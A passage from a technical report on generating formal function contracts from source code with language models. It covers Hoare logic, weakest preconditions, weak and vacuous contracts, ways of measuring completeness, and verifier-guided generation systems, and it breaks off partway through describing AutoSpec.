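# Generating function contracts from source code with language models

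## What a function contract is and how a verifier uses it

A function contract is a formal statement of what a function requires from the code that calls it (its preconditions) and what it guarantees in return (its postconditions). Programmers write both in a logical notation, usually right next to the function. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that the function satisfies the contract for every input the preconditions permit. Testing cannot establish this because a test suite runs the code on only some inputs and often misses the dangerous ones.

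Contracts have stayed rare because writing them is slow. Flanagan and Leino estimated in *Houdini, an Annotation Assistant for ESC/Java* (2000) that a programmer could add light contracts, aimed at crashes, to existing Java code at a few hundred lines an hour. Proving that a whole system does what it should takes far more work. Tu, Zhao and colleagues, in *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2026), cite 22 person-years for seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Language models can now read a function and write a contract for it, but most published tests of this ability use single short functions. Whether success there carries over to complete programs depends partly on what a contract requires of a function and what a verifier's approval establishes.

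### The contract of a short function

*Introduction to C program proof with Frama-C and its WP plugin* (Blanchard, 2020) uses a function that returns the absolute value of an integer as a first example. The function returns its argument if that is zero or positive, and the opposite number if it is negative. On an ordinary machine, a C `int` runs from −2³¹ to 2³¹ − 1. The lowest value, `INT_MIN`, has no positive counterpart because its opposite would be 2³¹, one more than the type can hold. The function works for every other `int`, so its contract needs a precondition that excludes `INT_MIN`.

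```c
/*@ requires x > INT_MIN;
    assigns  \nothing;
    ensures  x >= 0 ==> \result == x;
    ensures  x <  0 ==> \result == -x;  */
int abs(int x) {
    if (x < 0) return -x;
    return x;
}
```

The comment above the code is in ACSL, a contract notation for C. `requires` introduces a precondition, `ensures` a postcondition, and `\result` stands for the value that the function returns. The arrow `==>` is logical implication, which is true whenever its left side is false, so each `ensures` line constrains only its own case. (The `assigns` line concerns memory, and more on it below.)

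Blanchard introduces the precondition after a proof fails. The first version of the contract has no `requires` line, and WP, the proof component of the C analysis platform Frama-C, proves its postconditions. That proof assumes the arithmetic causes no runtime errors, such as overflow. When Blanchard turns on a separate option that adds checks for these errors, the proof fails at `-x`. The introductory guide to Dafny, a programming language with contracts built in, correctly gives the same function no precondition, because Dafny's integers have no upper or lower limit. A contract therefore depends on the language and its arithmetic as well as on what the function is meant to do.

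### Hoare triples, loops and termination

In 1969, Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* proposed a notation that connects a precondition, a piece of program and a description of its result. Textbooks now write it as {P} C {Q} and call it a Hoare triple. It means that if P is true before the code C runs, and C terminates, then Q is true afterwards. P and Q usually state some relation among the variables, as the contract of `abs` relates the result to `x`, and need not fix the value of every variable.

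Hoare gave a rule for each kind of statement, and the rule for loops matters most here, because it is the origin of the loop invariant. A verifier has no way to know in advance how many times a loop will run, so it needs a statement that is true when the loop begins and that each pass preserves. In symbols:

if {P ∧ B} S {P}, then {P} while B do S {¬B ∧ P}

Here B is the condition for continuing, S is the body of the loop and P is the invariant. After the loop, the verifier may use only P and the fact that B is false. In an example from the Dafny guide, a loop starts with i at 0 and adds 1 to it as long as i < n, where n is not negative. With the invariant 0 ≤ i, the verifier can conclude only that i is at least n when the loop ends. In fact i equals n, but the verifier can prove this only after someone adds i ≤ n to the invariant. Loop invariants are not part of the contract and callers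 never see them, but a correct contract will fail to verify if a necessary invariant is missing. A system that generates contracts for code with loops therefore usually has to generate invariants too.

Because of the proviso "and C terminates", a function that hangs forever satisfies every contract. This reading is known as partial correctness. For example, if B in the rule is "true", the loop never stops, and the conclusion contains "not true", which is false, so any postcondition follows. Hoare acknowledged that the rules gave no basis for proving termination. A verifier that proves only partial correctness therefore doesn't establish that a function ever returns. Total correctness requires that if P holds at the start, C terminates and Q holds when it does. To prove termination, a verifier looks for a quantity that gets smaller on every pass and cannot fall below some bound. In the counting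 loop, that quantity is n − i. Dafny requires such a proof by default and can often guess the quantity without help.

### From code to a question for a solver

Hoare's rules can show that a proof is valid, but they don't include a procedure for finding one. For that, most verifiers use the weakest-precondition calculus, which Edsger Dijkstra published in 1975. It works backwards from the postcondition Q to compute the least demanding condition on the starting state that guarantees Q after the code C runs, written wp(C, Q). For an assignment x := E, this condition is Q with E substituted for x. In one of Blanchard's examples, the code sets x to 43 × c and the postcondition is x = 258, so the weakest precondition is 43 × c = 258, which holds if c is 6 and fails if c is 7.

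The same steps work for `abs`. Its postcondition is (x ≥ 0 ⇒ r = x) ∧ (x < 0 ⇒ r = −x), where r is the result. When x is negative, the code sets r to −x, so the first half does not apply and substitution turns the second half into −x = −x, which is true. The other branch works the same way, so the postcondition puts no restriction on x. The overflow check adds the formula x < 0 ⇒ −x ≤ `INT_MAX`, which is false only when x = `INT_MIN`. The weakest precondition is therefore x > `INT_MIN`, as the contract states.

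The verifier must still prove that the stated precondition is strong enough, P ⇒ wp(C, Q). Formulas of this kind are called proof obligations, or verification conditions. The verifier hands them to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a formula about integers, arrays and similar objects can be true. *Combining Tests and Proofs for Better Software Verification* (Huang, Meyer and Oriol, 2026) explains that the solver searches for a counterexample, a set of values that makes P true and wp(C, Q) false. The proof succeeds when no such values exist. For `abs` without its `requires` line, the counterexample is `INT_MIN`.

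A failed verification is harder to interpret than a successful one. The guide to Dafny lists two main causes: the contract and the code disagree, or they agree but the tool cannot prove it. A solver can also run out of time. Huang and colleagues give the example of a function for finding the largest element of an array, whose loop stopped one element too early. The verifier reported only that a postcondition "may be violated", although the solver had found a specific counterexample, an array of 11,800 elements. Their tool reduced it to an array of two elements, 0 and 1. When a verifier rejects a contract that a language model wrote, the contract may be wrong, the code may have a bug, or a loop invariant may be missing, and the rejection alone does not show which.

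Automatic solvers cannot prove some obligations, typically those that need careful induction or non-linear arithmetic. A person can then write the proof steps in an interactive theorem prover, which checks each one.

### What a caller may rely on

The precondition binds the caller and the postcondition binds the function. In a test run this already helps to assign blame, as Huang and colleagues point out: a violated precondition is a bug in the caller, and a failure after the precondition has passed is a bug in the function. In a proof the division of duties does something more important. It lets the verifier treat each function separately. Consider a caller of `abs`:

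```c
//@ requires a > INT_MIN;
int use_abs(int a) {
    int d = abs(a);
    int t = abs(3);
    //@ assert d >= 0 && t == 3;
    return d;
}
```

The verifier checks `use_abs` without examining the body of `abs`. At each call, it must prove the precondition of `abs`. The second call meets it because 3 is greater than `INT_MIN`. The first meets it only because the `requires` line of `use_abs` makes its own callers meet the same condition, and the proof would fail without that line. After each call, the verifier may assume the postconditions of `abs`, which are enough to prove the assertion that d is not negative and that t is 3.

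A verifier can fail to prove a true assertion when the contract of a called function is too weak. The guide to Dafny gives an example in which the only postcondition of an absolute-value method is that the result is not negative. A caller passes 3 and asserts that the result is 3. The assertion is true and the method's body is in the same file, but the proof fails because Dafny ignores the body of every method except the one it is checking. It can use only the postcondition, which a method that always returned 0 would also satisfy.

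Contracts let proofs scale with the program. Hoare observed that the proved contract of a subroutine can serve as a lemma in the proof of any program that calls it, and that a programmer may replace the subroutine with any other that satisfies the same contract. The Java checker ESC/Java, on which Flanagan and Leino built their tool, can check a single routine without the rest of the program. The drawback is that a proof may rely on contracts that the verifier has not yet checked. When Blanchard verifies a caller whose callees are in other files, WP assumes the callees' postconditions. This is sensible for a library whose source code is unavailable, but risky if the library's contract is wrong.

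An unproved precondition can cause WP to prove later obligations that it shouldn't. In another of Blanchard's examples, a function calls `abs(INT_MIN)`, which breaks the contract, and then `abs(a)` for an arbitrary `a`. WP reports the first call as unproved but the second as proved, although `a` could also be `INT_MIN`. After the first call, WP assumes that the precondition held. This adds `INT_MIN < INT_MIN` to its assumptions, and anything can be proved from a false assumption. If the two calls are swapped, WP proves neither. A count of proved obligations can therefore mislead when any obligation remains unproved.

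Functions that change memory also need a frame condition, a clause that states which memory the function may change and so implies that everything else stays the same. For a C function that swaps the values behind two pointers `a` and `b`, the clause is `assigns *a, *b`; for `abs`, it is `assigns \nothing`. Without it, a proof about the caller would have to allow for the call having changed any memory within reach.

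### The notations

Research on contract generation uses a few notations, and the notation determines which code a system can work on and how a proof proceeds.

| Notation | Code it describes | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| JML | Java | Contracts sit in comments; verifiers such as OpenJML and KeY check them |
| ACSL | C | Contracts sit in comments; Frama-C's WP component checks them |
| Dafny | Dafny, a language of its own | Contracts belong to the language; the verifier rests on the Z3 solver |
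| Verus | Rust | Contracts sit in the Rust source, in a syntax close to Rust; an SMT solver does the proving |
| Rocq (formerly Coq) | Its own functional language, or a formal model of other code | A person or an agent supplies the proof steps; a small trusted core checks them |

Eiffel and SPARK also have contracts built in, and C++ gains them with its 2026 standard.

### Inferring contracts before language models

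Researchers were trying to spare programmers this work long before language models could process code. Newer systems are still compared against two tools from around 2000, Houdini and Daikon, which take opposite approaches.

Houdini, a tool by Flanagan and Leino, generates a large set of candidate clauses from templates and then checks them with ESC/Java. For an integer field, for example, it generates all six comparisons (<, ≤, =, ≠, ≥, >) with other integer fields and with a few constants such as −1, 0 and 1; for an object reference, it generates the clause that the reference is not null. It inserts all the candidates into the program, including contradictory ones, runs ESC/Java, and deletes every candidate that ESC/Java refutes. Deleting one candidate may remove the support for another, so Houdini repeats the cycle until ESC/Java refutes no more. The remaining candidates are the largest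 subset that ESC/Java accepts as a whole. On a 36,000-line program, Houdini generated 25,703 candidates and kept 31% of them, including some that hold in any Java program, such as that an array's length is at least −1. The run took 62 hours and reduced ESC/Java's warnings about the program from 3,615 to 774, under the optimistic assumption that library calls behave well.

*The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) describes a tool that infers contracts from a program's runs. Daikon records the values of variables at the entry and exit of each function, tests 75 kinds of property against the record, and reports those that always held and are unlikely to be due to chance. Properties at entry become likely preconditions, and those at exit likely postconditions, but they may not hold in other runs. On a small stack class, Daikon correctly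 found that the "is full" method returns true exactly when the top index is the last index of the array. It also reported that the stack never contains a null element, which the class does not require, because the test suite never pushed a null.

So Daikon's preconditions partly describe the tests. Houdini's have a similar weakness, because Houdini keeps a candidate precondition if every call in the current program happens to satisfy it. If a routine is never called, Houdini keeps even the precondition "false", and Flanagan and Leino used this to detect dead code.

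The deeper limit on both tools is the kind of property they can express. Houdini joins its surviving guesses with "and" and cannot combine them with "or" or "if … then". Flanagan and Leino accepted this restriction because it keeps the number of rounds linear in the number of candidates, while arbitrary combinations would make it exponential. For `abs`, Houdini's templates would probably yield that the result is at least 0 and at least x, which is also true of a function that always returns the largest integer. The two lines that define an absolute value are implications, so Houdini cannot produce them, and it does not try `INT_MIN` as a constant. Daikon would do better here because it can find linear relations and make a property conditional on which return statement ran. But its precondition would reflect the range of inputs in the recorded runs, and it will not report a property outside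 its 75 kinds unless a user adds it. Misu, Ma and Lopes (2026) conclude in *VeriAct* that fixed templates and grammars produce overly simple contracts that miss much of what programs do.

A language model has no such list, so it can write any clause the notation allows, including an implication with a constant inferred from the code. It can also use the meaning of comments and names, which neither of the older tools interprets. Systems such as SpecGen and AutoSpec rely on this flexibility. They generate contracts with a language model and revise them after feedback from a verifier. However, nothing in the model's own procedure guarantees that a clause is true.

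### The task

In the rest of this report, contract generation means producing a contract from existing source code, with or without comments, along with any loop invariants the verifier needs. Experiments differ in how much the input reveals beyond the code itself. Misu and colleagues renamed every class in their Java benchmarks to `Solution` and every method to `solve`, because a model can infer most of what it needs from a method named `search` in a class named `BinarySearch` without reading the body.

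Two related tasks use the same tools as contract generation, and it is easy to mistake results on them for results on contract generation. The first is writing code that satisfies a given contract. For example, an exercise in the guide to Dafny gives a postcondition for a function that searches an array, requiring any non-negative result to be the position of the key, and asks the reader to write the body. A single statement that always returns −1 satisfies this postcondition. The second task is proving that code satisfies a given contract. AutoRocq, an agent that Tu and colleagues built, takes proof obligations that Frama-C has already derived from annotated C programs and searches for a sequence of proof steps that Rocq accepts.

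When a model writes code or finds a proof, the contract is fixed in advance, so the verifier's acceptance settles whether the answer meets the contract, even if the contract is weak. In contract generation, the code already exists and the model writes the contract, so it can get a contract accepted by promising very little. For example, the postcondition `ensures true` holds for any function.

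## When a contract is correct and when it says enough

A good contract must be true of the function and specific enough to exclude wrong results. These requirements can conflict. A contract that contains only `ensures true` meets the first but is useless because it excludes no result. Both requirements have exact definitions, but a verifier checks only the first.

### Correctness and completeness as sets

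Consider a function that has no side effects and always returns the same result for the same input. Let V be the inputs on which it should work and f(x) the right result for an input x. The right behaviours form a set of input-output pairs:

R = {(x, f(x)) : x ∈ V}

For `abs`, R contains (3, 3) and (−3, 3), and V leaves out `INT_MIN`. A contract with precondition P and postcondition Q also describes a set of pairs, the ones it permits:

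A = {(x, y) : x ∈ V and P(x) ⇒ Q(x, y)}

*SpecRL* (2026), a method for training models to write contracts, uses the same implication. A contract therefore allows any result when the input violates its precondition.

A contract is correct if it permits every right pair (R ⊆ A) and its precondition admits no input outside V. It is complete if it also permits no wrong pair, so that A = R. The condition on the precondition comes from *Beyond Postconditions* (Richter and Wehrheim, 2025). The first version of the `abs` contract fails this condition because it had no `requires` line and so admits `INT_MIN`.

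Richter and Wehrheim define completeness using programs instead of pairs. A contract is complete if every program that returns a wrong result on some valid input violates it. The two definitions are equivalent. If A contains a wrong pair (x, y), a program that returns y on x and the right result everywhere else has a bug but still satisfies the contract. If A contains no wrong pair, every program that returns a wrong result on a valid input violates the contract.

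When a model writes a contract for existing code, the code usually supplies f, on the assumption that it does what its programmers intended. If a verifier then proves that the code satisfies the contract, the contract is correct. The proof is not evidence that the contract is complete, because it covers only this program, and completeness depends on which other programs satisfy the contract.

Papers use different names for these properties. Many call a correct contract "sound" and a complete one "strong". *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a test environment for contracts in Rust, swaps the meanings of "sound" and "complete", so a postcondition that allows wrong results is unsound.

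### Contracts that promise nothing

With `ensures true` as the only postcondition, A contains every possible pair. Such a contract is correct for any function, as long as its precondition allows only valid inputs, but a caller can't use it to infer anything about the function's result.

Any function also satisfies a contract with `requires false`, but for a different reason. The verifier must prove P ⇒ wp(C, Q), which is true for every Q when P is false, so it would accept `requires false` with `ensures \result == 42` as a contract for `abs`. This contract also permits every pair. It is worse for callers than `ensures true`, because they cannot prove a false precondition outside dead code, so no verified program could use the function.

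Clauses that look harmless on their own, such as `x > 10` and `x < 5`, can also contradict each other. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026), the October revision of *VeriAct*, examined the contracts from Houdini that passed the verifier. In 90.7% of those that had a postcondition, the precondition rejected every valid input. Nothing in these runs refuted candidate preconditions, so contradictory ones accumulated.

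*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) is a tool that certifies whether a Dafny contract determines the result. It detects contradictory preconditions by asking Dafny to prove `false` from the precondition. If the proof succeeds, the precondition contradicts itself. If it fails, the precondition can probably be met, although the solver may have missed a contradiction.

A postcondition can also contradict itself, so that no result satisfies it. A verifier that requires termination rejects such a contract if any input can reach the function body. The contradiction is dangerous in library functions whose contracts the verifier assumes without checking, because assuming a false postcondition after a call makes everything that follows provable.

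### A contract that passed

Vacuous contracts are easy to spot once someone looks. The example with which Misu and colleagues open their argument is harder, because it looks like a reasonable piece of work. The Java method `changeCase` swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. Written a little more briefly than in the benchmark, it reads:

```java
char changeCase(char c) {
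    if ('a' <= c && c <= 'z') return (char)(c - 'a' + 'A');
    if ('A' <= c && c <= 'Z') return (char)(c - 'A' + 'a');
    return c;
}
```

A language model produced this contract, and the verifier OpenJML accepted it:

```java
//@ requires 'A' <= c && c <= 'z';
//@ ensures ('a' <= c && c <= 'z') ==> ('A' <= \result && \result <= 'Z');
```

A complete contract needs one line for each case and no precondition:

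```java
//@ ensures ('a' <= c && c <= 'z') ==> \result == (char)(c - 'a' + 'A');
//@ ensures ('A' <= c && c <= 'Z') ==> \result == (char)(c - 'A' + 'a');
//@ ensures (c < 'A' || ('Z' < c && c < 'a') || 'z' < c) ==> \result == c;
```

A Java `char` has 65,536 possible values, and the generated precondition admits 58 of them. For the 26 lowercase letters, the postcondition allows any uppercase letter as the result. The other 32 admitted inputs are the uppercase letters and the six characters between `Z` and `a` in the character table, such as the underscore. For these, the contract allows any result, so a function that always returned `Q` would satisfy it. The original function has 58 input-output pairs on the admitted inputs, while the contract permits 26 × 26 + 32 × 65,536 = 2,097,828.

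The precondition is also too strong. The method handles `+` by returning it, but a caller that passes `+` will not verify. The contract needs a stronger postcondition and a weaker precondition, but OpenJML accepts it without reporting either problem.

Weak contracts for other tasks often look like this one, with clauses that are all true and relevant but omit the most important property. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) gives the example of a function that finds the largest element of a list, with a postcondition that only requires the result to be in the list. A function that returned the smallest element would also satisfy it. In *Verus-SpecGym*, from May 2026, one task asks for the rectangle with the smallest ratio of squared perimeter to area. The contract written by gpt5.3-codex required the rectangle to be feasible but did not require its ratio to be the smallest.

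### Killing mutants

Researchers estimate a contract's completeness by checking it against a sample of wrong programs, since they can't check it against all of them. They make mutants of the code, for example by replacing `<` with `<=` or deleting a statement, and run the verifier on each. If the proof fails, the mutant counts as "killed". The estimate is the share of mutants killed.

Misu and colleagues tried this on `changeCase` with 33 mutants. The generated contract scored 0.36, the empty contract `ensures true` scored 0.09, and an exact contract scored 0.94. These scores rank the contracts correctly, but the exact contract should score 1 and the empty one 0. The exact contract falls short because two of the mutants behave like the original. The empty contract scores above 0 because OpenJML cannot prove a range check in some mutants, which has nothing to do with the contract. Removing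 the harmful precondition raises the generated contract's score only to 0.39, and that gain comes from another failed range check.

A mutant may survive because it behaves like the original program, rather than because the contract is weak. Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025), in *MutDafny*, manually examined 284 mutants that Dafny contracts had failed to kill, and identified five weak contracts in real-world programs. A low mutation score may therefore reflect harmless mutations, and checking this takes manual work or extra test runs.

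Mutants killed for the wrong reason inflate the score. For instance, a mutation can break a loop's termination proof regardless of the postcondition. In a sample of 55 Java contracts, Misu and colleagues found that only 27% of the kills came from a postcondition that excluded the mutant's behaviour. Timeouts accounted for 32% and other failed proofs for 40%. Even so, the score correlated fairly well with human ratings of completeness (rank correlation 0.72). It seems good enough for ranking contracts but of little help in repairing them.

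A related method changes the output instead of the code. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, takes a test case with a known result, substitutes a wrong result, and uses the verifier to check whether the contract still holds. One test is for a function that returns the elements two arrays share. For [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the expected result is [4, 5]. GPT-4 wrote a contract with two postconditions, that every element of the result is in both arrays and that no element occurs twice. The contract rejects the wrong result [6] but accepts [4], because it doesn't require all shared elements to appear. The contract scored 0.6, although human reviewers had labelled it strong. Changing one implication (`==>`) to an equivalence (`<==>`) fixes it.

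The method depends on the tests, a good choice of wrong outputs, and a convention for failed proofs. Lahiri counts a failed proof as a rejection, which is a reasonable guess if the contract has already passed with the right output. Misu and colleagues are stricter and count a rejection only when the verifier proves it.

A completeness score of this kind means little on its own, because `ensures false` rejects every output, right or wrong. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026), a postcondition benchmark, therefore treats any set of postconditions that fails its correctness tests as incomplete.

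### Comparing with a reference contract

If an expert has written a complete contract for the function, a verifier can try to prove that the generated contract is equivalent to it. The two preconditions must allow the same inputs, and on those inputs the two postconditions must allow the same results. Such a proof covers every input and needs no tests or mutants.

A failure to match is less informative. Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, compared 188 contracts that their system had written from English descriptions with the references in VERINA, a benchmark for the proof language Lean. They could prove 150 equivalent. They traced 16 of the other 38 to defects in the reference contracts, 14 to harmless differences in the preconditions, and three to ambiguous descriptions. Only five generated contracts deviated from the task, although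 a count of matches would have treated all 38 as the system's errors.

Equivalence also gives no partial credit. As Lahiri points out, `ensures true` and a contract one clause short of complete both score zero. *SpecAgent* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a system for C code that also uses the probe described below, gives partial credit by comparing contracts clause by clause. Its recall is the share of reference clauses that some generated clause matches. A reference clause that follows only from several generated clauses together would presumably count as missing.

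The greater difficulty is that most code has no reference contract, which is why anyone would want a model to write one.

### Calling the function twice

The determinacy probe needs neither tests nor references. It calls the function twice with the same input and asks the verifier to prove that the results are equal:

```
m := f(x);
n := f(x);
assert m == n;
```

The assertion is true for any deterministic function. But the verifier doesn't use the body of f, only the fact that m and n both satisfy the postcondition for x, so it can prove the assertion only if the contract allows a single result. The generated contract for `changeCase` fails because, when the input is `b`, it allows m to be `A` and n to be `B`.

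Suppose a verifier has proved that f terminates and satisfies its contract on every input the precondition admits, and has also proved the assertion that any two results the contract permits for the same input are equal. Then the contract permits only f(x) for each admitted input x. Since the contract is correct, it permits f(x), and by the assertion, any result y that it permits for x must equal f(x).

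A failed probe is weaker evidence, because the solver may have missed a true equality. Silva and colleagues describe a function that adds neighbouring elements of a sequence. Its contract fixes the length of the result and each of its elements, but Dafny does not infer on its own that two sequences with equal elements are equal, so the proof fails until someone adds that step.

To show that a contract is weak, *DafnyCert* looks for a second implementation that satisfies the same contract and an input for which the two return different results. One method in a benchmark computes how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too high. Its only postcondition is that the result is not negative. Given one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the method returns 462, but a version that always returns 0 also verifies.

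*DafnyCert* settled 91.3% of 3,910 verified Dafny methods automatically, and the finished set of certificates contradicted 16.3% of the benchmarks' labels. In one benchmark, VeriEquivBench, 70.2% of the contracts labelled strong in single-method files were weak. The ladder method's contract was among those labelled strong. Judging a contract by whether it looks thorough is evidently unreliable.

### What the probe misses

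The proof covers only inputs that the precondition admits. The contract `requires c == 'b'; ensures \result == 'B'` is correct for `changeCase` and passes the probe, but it covers only one of the 65,536 inputs. A determinate contract is complete only if its precondition admits every valid input, which has to be checked separately. Misu and colleagues do this by running valid test inputs against the precondition, which shows that the generated contract rejects `+` and `~`. Two experienced Java programmers who rated 350 methods for the same work judged that 70% needed no explicit precondition, so a `requires` line on a simple function is worth checking.

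A precondition may also allow inputs that the task rules out. Another *Verus-SpecGym* task guarantees that at least n − 1 of the n input rectangles share a common point. Both gpt5.3-codex and gemini-3.1pro left this guarantee out of the precondition, and without it nobody can prove that a correct program's output is correct.

The probe in *SpecAgent* compares return values, which is not enough for functions that change memory. For example, a function that swaps the values behind two pointers returns nothing. Silva and colleagues give each call its own copy of the mutable inputs and compare the final states of those copies as well as the return values.

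Even then, the missing property can be hard to state. In *Complete contracts through specification drivers*, Naumchev and Meyer (2016) wrote a natural-looking contract for a stack, which requires that after a push the top element is the new one and the stack is not empty. They then wrote a "stack" that stores only the last element pushed, and the verifier AutoProof proved it correct. The contract omits the rule that a push followed by a pop restores the original stack. This rule involves two operations, so neither operation's postcondition can state it directly. Naumchev and Meyer therefore add a routine that only pushes and then pops, with the postcondition that the stack is unchanged. The verifier can prove that routine correct only if the contracts of both operations are strong enough.

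### Complete contracts that tell the reader nothing new

Suppose the code sorts a list of integers by insertion. One possible postcondition is `r == insertionSort(a)`, where `insertionSort` is a mathematical function that repeats the algorithm step by step. It is complete, and the probe succeeds immediately. Another possibility describes the result:

```dafny
ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] <= r[j]
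ensures multiset(r) == multiset(a)
```

The upper line requires ascending order. The lower line requires a permutation, meaning that each value occurs as often in the result as in the input. Without the lower line, the function could return a list of zeros, and without the upper line it could return the input unchanged. Together they allow only one result for each input, because the smallest value must come first with all its repeats, followed by the next smallest, up to the largest. This contract permits the same input-output pairs as the one that repeats the algorithm, so the two score the same on any measure of completeness.

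A caller that wants to run a binary search on a sorting function's result needs to know that the result is in order. A descriptive contract states this directly. A contract transcribed from the code states only that the result matches a mathematical version of insertion sort, so the caller must prove by induction that insertion sort sorts. The transcribed contract also inherits the code's errors. If the loop stops one element early, so does the mathematical function, and verification still succeeds.

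*AuXSpec* (2026), a system that turns informal problem descriptions into contracts, gives its model a rule against transcription. The function's result may appear in relations that constrain it, but never alone on the left of an equation whose right side computes it. Applied strictly, this rule would forbid the complete contract for `changeCase`, because every line has that form. There may be little to specify about such a short function beyond what its code does.

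An equation can be worthwhile if its right side is simpler than the code. Feng and colleagues specify a test for non-prime numbers with a definition that counts all the divisors of n. The code is faster because it stops at the square root of n. Proving that the two agree requires the theorem that a composite number has a divisor greater than 1 and no larger than its square root. The proof therefore checks that the code can safely stop there, which a contract that repeated the loop would not do.

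### Leaving the result open

All this assumes one right result for each input. For a function that returns a random element of a list, the postcondition that the result is in the list may be all that can be specified, and the probe will fail. Silva and colleagues exclude such functions from their definition of strength. Feng and colleagues give a more general definition, in which each input has a set of intended outputs and a complete contract accepts all of them and rejects everything else.

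Deterministic functions can also have more than one acceptable result. The shared elements of two arrays could be returned as [4, 5] or [5, 4], and Lahiri objects to requiring a unique output for this reason. Likewise, if a function sorts customer records by surname, the order and permutation clauses do not determine which of two Smiths comes first. A contract could specify the order that the code always produces, but programmers could then no longer replace the function with a faster sort that treats ties differently. Hoare saw this freedom to replace code as one of the advantages of contracts. Two of the contracts that Feng and colleagues examined did contain restrictions that nobody had asked for, such as a tie-breaking rule.

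Whether a sort's contract should specify the order of tied records depends on the callers. A program that sorts by first name and then by surname needs the second sort to keep records with the same surname in their earlier order, so a contract that allows any order for ties is too weak for that program. The sort's code does not show whether its tie order is guaranteed or incidental.

If a specification omits an important requirement, code that violates the requirement can still pass verification. Silva and colleagues give the example of IronFleet, a verified distributed system written in Dafny. Its specification did not require the system to execute each request exactly once, although the implementation did so. Researchers who studied the system used a small patch to disable the removal of duplicate requests, and the patched system still verified.

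## How a model and a verifier produce a contract together

In most systems that generate contracts, a language model writes a contract and any loop invariants, a verifier tries to prove that the code satisfies them, and the model revises them if the proof fails. A proof does not show that the contract is complete, so a system that stops at the first successful proof may produce a weak contract.

### Several rounds on one function

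Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations*, use a search function as one of their examples. Here it is in a version for integers:

```dafny
// Returns an index where x occurs in a, or -1 if not found.
method LinearSearch(a: array<int>, x: int) returns (index: int)
{
  for i := 0 to a.Length {
    if a[i] == x { return i; }
  }
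  return -1;
}
```

The model gets this code along with general instructions on writing Dafny contracts. Suppose it answers with two postconditions and no loop invariant:

```dafny
ensures index == -1 ==> forall j :: 0 <= j < a.Length ==> x != a[j]
ensures 0 <= index ==> index < a.Length && x == a[index]
```

Dafny first checks syntax and types. Errors at this stage are fairly easy to repair because the message points to the faulty text, and newer models rarely make them. Faria and colleagues found such errors in 27% of outputs from GPT-4 (2023) but only 1% of outputs from Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025).

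Then comes the proof attempt. The lower postcondition succeeds, since the function returns `i` only when `a[i]` is `x`. The upper one fails at `return -1`. The code does satisfy it, but the answer contains no invariant about the elements already searched. Dafny reports which postcondition it could not prove and at which return. The system puts this report into a new prompt together with the failed answer, and the model, if it finds the cause, adds the missing line:

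```dafny
invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < i ==> x != a[j]
```

When the loop ends, `i` equals the length of the array, so the invariant covers every element and the proof succeeds.

Dafny would have reported the same failure if a bug had made the loop skip the first element, or if the contract had wrongly specified that −1 means an empty array. The model therefore has to infer the cause from the code. After a timeout, the contract and invariants may be correct, and the fix may be a proof helper, such as an assertion that gives the solver an intermediate step.

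The accepted contract is still incomplete, because it permits a result of −2. Faria and colleagues catch this with test code that calls the function and asserts the expected result. Dafny has to prove those assertions from the contract alone, so it can't prove them if the contract permits −2. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote this weak contract in one attempt and included the missing clause, `-1 <= index < a.Length`, in another. It also once wrote a contract guaranteeing that the result is the first index at which `x` occurs, which is true of the code but more than the comment requires. Ordinary tests don't catch this error, so a programmer has to add an assertion that should fail, for instance that a search for 3 in [3, 2, 1, 3] returns 0. If Dafny can prove that assertion, the contract is too strong.

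### When the error message is not enough

*SpecGen* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system for Java that begins with a conversation much like the one above. The conversation lasts up to ten rounds. The verifier OpenJML checks each answer, and the next prompt contains a single error message, with advice if the error is common. The model was a November 2023 version of gpt-3.5-turbo. The test set had 385 programs that averaged a little over 20 lines. With ten trials per program, the conversation alone produced contracts that OpenJML accepted for 218 of the 385 programs.

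Many of the rejected contracts were nearly right. The model had found the right form for a clause but chosen a wrong operator, often in the bounds of a loop variable, and the error messages were too general to help it find the mistake. SpecGen therefore has a second phase in which it edits the clauses without the model. It swaps "for all" with "there exists", "and" with "or", plus with minus, or one comparison operator with another, alone or in combination. From `x < n + 1`, for example, it derives `x <= n + 1`, `x < n - 1` and `x <= n - 1`. It then submits one version of each clause to OpenJML, replaces each version that fails with another version of the same clause, and repeats. It prefers versions with few changes. If all versions of a clause fail, it drops the clause.

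The second phase raised the number of accepted contracts from 218 to 279. AutoSpec, the best rival system, reached 247 and Houdini 98. Programs with loops gained most. SpecGen succeeded on 23 of 24 programs with a single unbranched loop, compared with 12 for the conversation alone. On the 21 programs with nested loops, it succeeded on 13, compared with four. When Ma and colleagues switched off the changes to comparisons, the total fell to 223, only five more than before the second phase.

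However, this search does not favour strong contracts over weak ones. Changing "for all" to "there exists" usually weakens a clause, and if SpecGen drops every clause, the empty contract still passes. Ma and colleagues asked 15 doctoral students to rate some of the results, and SpecGen's contracts averaged 4.54 out of 5, close to the 4.83 for contracts by experts. The sample consisted of 15 programs that Houdini and Daikon could also handle, so it was probably skewed towards easy programs.

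*AutoReSpec* (Ayon and Ahmed, 2026) switches models when a conversation gets stuck. It starts with a cheaper model such as Llama 3. If that model runs out of rounds, a stronger one such as GPT-4o receives the last failed contract and the verifier's error, but not the rest of the conversation. In April 2026 Ayon and Ahmed reported accepted contracts for 119 of the 120 programs in SpecGen's benchmark, compared with 100 for SpecGen. That result depends on having ten trials for each program, and on average a trial succeeded only 69% of the time.

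### Smaller pieces and more facts

Longer programs cause other failures. A model may overlook part of its input, and a wrong clause from one round returns in the next prompt, where it can lead to more wrong clauses. Wen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Enchanting Program Specification Synthesis by Large Language Models*, built AutoSpec to prevent both. It works on C programs and proceeds as follows:

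1. A static analysis, which examines the code without running it, finds every function and loop and records which contains or calls which.
2. AutoSpec puts a placeholder at each of these places and has the model fill one at a time, with callees before their callers (a later section returns to this order).
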